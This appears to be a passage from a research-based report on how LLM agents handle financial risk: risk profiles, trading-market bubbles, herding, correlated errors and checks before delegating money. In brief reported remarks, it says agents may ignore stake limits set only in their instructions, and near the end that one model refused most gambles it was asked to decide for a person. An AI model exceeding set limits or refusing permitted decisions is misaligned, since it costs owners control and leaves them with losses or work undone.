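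Ross and Lo argue that no sensible rule would depend almost entirely on one of a client's answers, though they don't claim to know the right portfolio for each client. American suitability standards also require an adviser to consider the other answers. An adventurous 63-year-old who needs the money in two years shouldn't get the same advice as an adventurous 30-year-old. The study probably overstates the problem somewhat, because its invented clients' characteristics were almost unrelated to one another, while a real client's stated attitude to risk may already reflect age and income. The study also covers only one developer's models and doesn't measure how the portfolios would have performed.

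If the user says nothing about risk, the model uses its own attitude to risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had each of three models answer an investor questionnaire from the brokerage Charles Schwab 100 times in the role of an individual investor. A higher score means a greater tolerance for risk.

| Description in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
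|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse individual | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral individual | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking individual | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

By default, GPT-4o scored as a moderately aggressive investor and the other two models as moderate ones. These differences between models are small compared with the effect of how the investor was described. "Risk-seeking" raised the score by 14 to 19 points, and "risk-averse" lowered it by 10 to 13. "Inexperienced" lowered it even further, partly because the questionnaire includes questions about investment knowledge. The models are from 2024 and were playing an investor, so their scores may not reflect the advice they would give one.

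Stating a risk attitude therefore works, but the advice can then depend on it too much. A user who writes only "aggressive" gives the agent less information than they may think.

### What happens when many agents trade

If many people delegate to agents, the agents will trade with each other. Researchers have tested the consequences in a market where human traders often create bubbles, pushing the price far above what a share is worth before it crashes. Each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, cash earns 5% interest, and the organizers buy back every share for 14 at the end. At a price of 14, the average dividend of 0.7 gives the same 5% return as cash, so 14 is the right price in every period.

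*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 groups of people with markets of 20 copies of the same model, and concluded that models mostly trade more rationally than people. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) ran a similar market with 14 models, but emphasized that agents trade with human biases and create bubbles. Both papers measured the average squared gap between the price and 14. The table shows its square root, which is easier to compare with the price.

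| Traders | Typical gap from 14 | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | Henning and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | Ouyang and Sui |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | Ouyang and Sui |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | Henning and colleagues |
| Grok-2 | 4 | Henning and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Henning and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | Ouyang and Sui |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | Ouyang and Sui |

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Some models produce bubbles and others price the share almost perfectly, but even the worst models came closer to the share's fundamental value of 14 than the human groups did. This comparison is rough, because the human markets ran for 30 periods and Ouyang and Sui's ran for 20. Llama 3.3 70B priced the share far better than Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly older model of the same size. Mixing models in one market sometimes reduced bubbles among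 the models prone to them, but some mixed markets did about as badly as the worse model alone.

Ouyang and Sui's evidence for human biases in individual agents is weaker than it looks. They found that agents were more likely to sell shares that had risen above their purchase price, a known mistake in people called the disposition effect. But the study set the purchase price of each agent's initial shares at 14, so a gain on those shares means that they are overpriced and selling is correct. Agents also expected recent price rises to continue. This would be an error in estimating what a share is worth, but the agents had to forecast the market price, and in a market of trend followers a rise may well continue for a while.

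The experiment's most practical result is that prompts designed to suppress particular biases made bubbles smaller, and prompts designed to encourage them made bubbles larger.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, studies herding, which means copying other traders instead of using one's own information. The economists repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing its 32 financial professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Traders take turns deciding whether to trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time.

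In the simplest version, the price starts at 50. A trader with good news should value the asset at 70 and buy, which raises the price to 70. If the next trader gets bad news, the two signals cancel out, so this trader should value the asset at 50 and sell. Traders should always follow their own signals here, because the price already includes what the earlier trades revealed.

Across the versions, the models made rational decisions 56% to 92% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their own signal in at most 5% of decisions, always to trade against the crowd, while the professionals ignored theirs in about 20%. Multiplying the payoffs, up to millions of pounds, made no difference. This doesn't contradict the results on stakes, because these models mainly had to interpret evidence, and they are also older.

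The models gave very few rational answers after one change, which made a red signal mean good news and a green one bad news. An agent can therefore reason well about a familiar market but fail in one with unfamiliar conventions.

### Ten agents, 1.4 opinions

Even rational agents can be a problem if they all make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measured this with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which bet on the right answers to questions with two options. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. If N forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

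N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten copies, this is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies barely helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/0.70, or 1.43. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time.

Training on human preferences seems to cause much of the similarity. In Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from several stages of training, direct preference optimization raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Using models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a test about common misconceptions, so models may fail together more often on them than on ordinary forecasts.

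Larger models from different developers also share errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model decide how prediction markets should pay out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

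A user who consults three agents may therefore get little more than one opinion, so their agreement is weak evidence that a trade is good. The larger danger is that thousands of customers' agents could buy or sell the same thing at the same moment. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, expect a similar effect in shopping, where agents built on a few similar models could make demand more uniform. Their paper is conceptual, and nobody has yet measured such an effect on a real stock exchange.

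### When two agents share a decision

Many risky choices are joint, as when business partners decide how much to invest. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied such choices with a foraging game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* A player picks one of nine locations. Locations further out offer more food but a higher chance that a predator attacks, and players have to learn that chance by experience. After 120 rounds alone, each player joins a partner for 60 rounds. Both choose a location, and the pair forages halfway between the two.

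Researchers gave 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B a cautious, neutral or bold personality and compared them with 764 people. Partners moved toward each other in both groups. The bolder partner conceded more among people, while the more cautious partner conceded more among the agents. People also tended to concede after their partner did, but the agents showed no measurable sign of this.

This could be a problem for someone who wants a cautious agent. Alone, cautious agents chose location 3.1 on average, and the predator caught them in about 15% of rounds. Bold agents chose location 7.2. When a cautious and a bold agent played together, their choices averaged 5.7, somewhat closer to the bold agent's preference. The cautious agents collected about twice as much reward per round as they did alone, but the predator caught them in 42% of rounds, nearly three times as often.

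Like people, the agents claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures, but how they assigned responsibility was almost unrelated to how much they compromised. An owner who asks an agent why a joint decision went wrong may therefore learn little about what it will do next time.

The experiment used one model, and the personalities may have made its behavior more rigid than usual. Wording also matters in negotiations and conflicts, since the models Payne tested took more risks in some military scenarios when the same stakes were presented as a threat. An agent that negotiates for someone should have a limit on the risk it may accept that the other side's agent can't change.

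### Checks before handing over money

A useful test of an agent resembles the job it will do. If the agent will manage $50,000, the test questions should involve that amount in the same currency, and the agent should have the same tools. A test that uses points or $10 bets doesn't measure how the agent chooses under those conditions.

The test also has to include rare outcomes, which a short trial will probably miss. Suppose a strategy earns $1 in 99 rounds out of 100 and loses $150 in the other. It loses 51 cents per round on average, but a trial of 50 rounds has a 60% chance of showing only profits. It takes about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once. A better method is to put the bad outcome into a simulation and observe what the agent does next. The simulation should continue for many rounds after that, because the small models that went bankrupt on slot machines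 did so by continuing to bet after losses.

Users should enforce limits on stakes outside the model, in the brokerage account or the software that sends the orders, because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. A limit on each trade isn't enough, because an agent that stakes 2% of its money on each trade and loses 5 cents per dollar staked will still lose about 18% over 200 trades. The agent also needs a limit on its total loss, after which trading stops until a person has looked at the account.

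The instructions should describe the user's attitude to risk concretely. Instead of calling it "moderate", a user can write how much they could lose without changing their plans, when they need the money and what would happen if it fell short. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models' choices were most stable when the prompt stated the consequence of a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. When the prompt gave only a quantity, such as revenue or a number of trips, and left the model to judge how much a low result mattered, choices changed more with the wording. In some cases, most of the change came from adding an instruction to maximize the quantity. Writing "maximize my returns" is therefore risky unless the user means it literally.

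Users should repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the model. Unlike its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the token gambles when choosing for a person. An agent that refuses to decide can leave its owner holding a falling investment.
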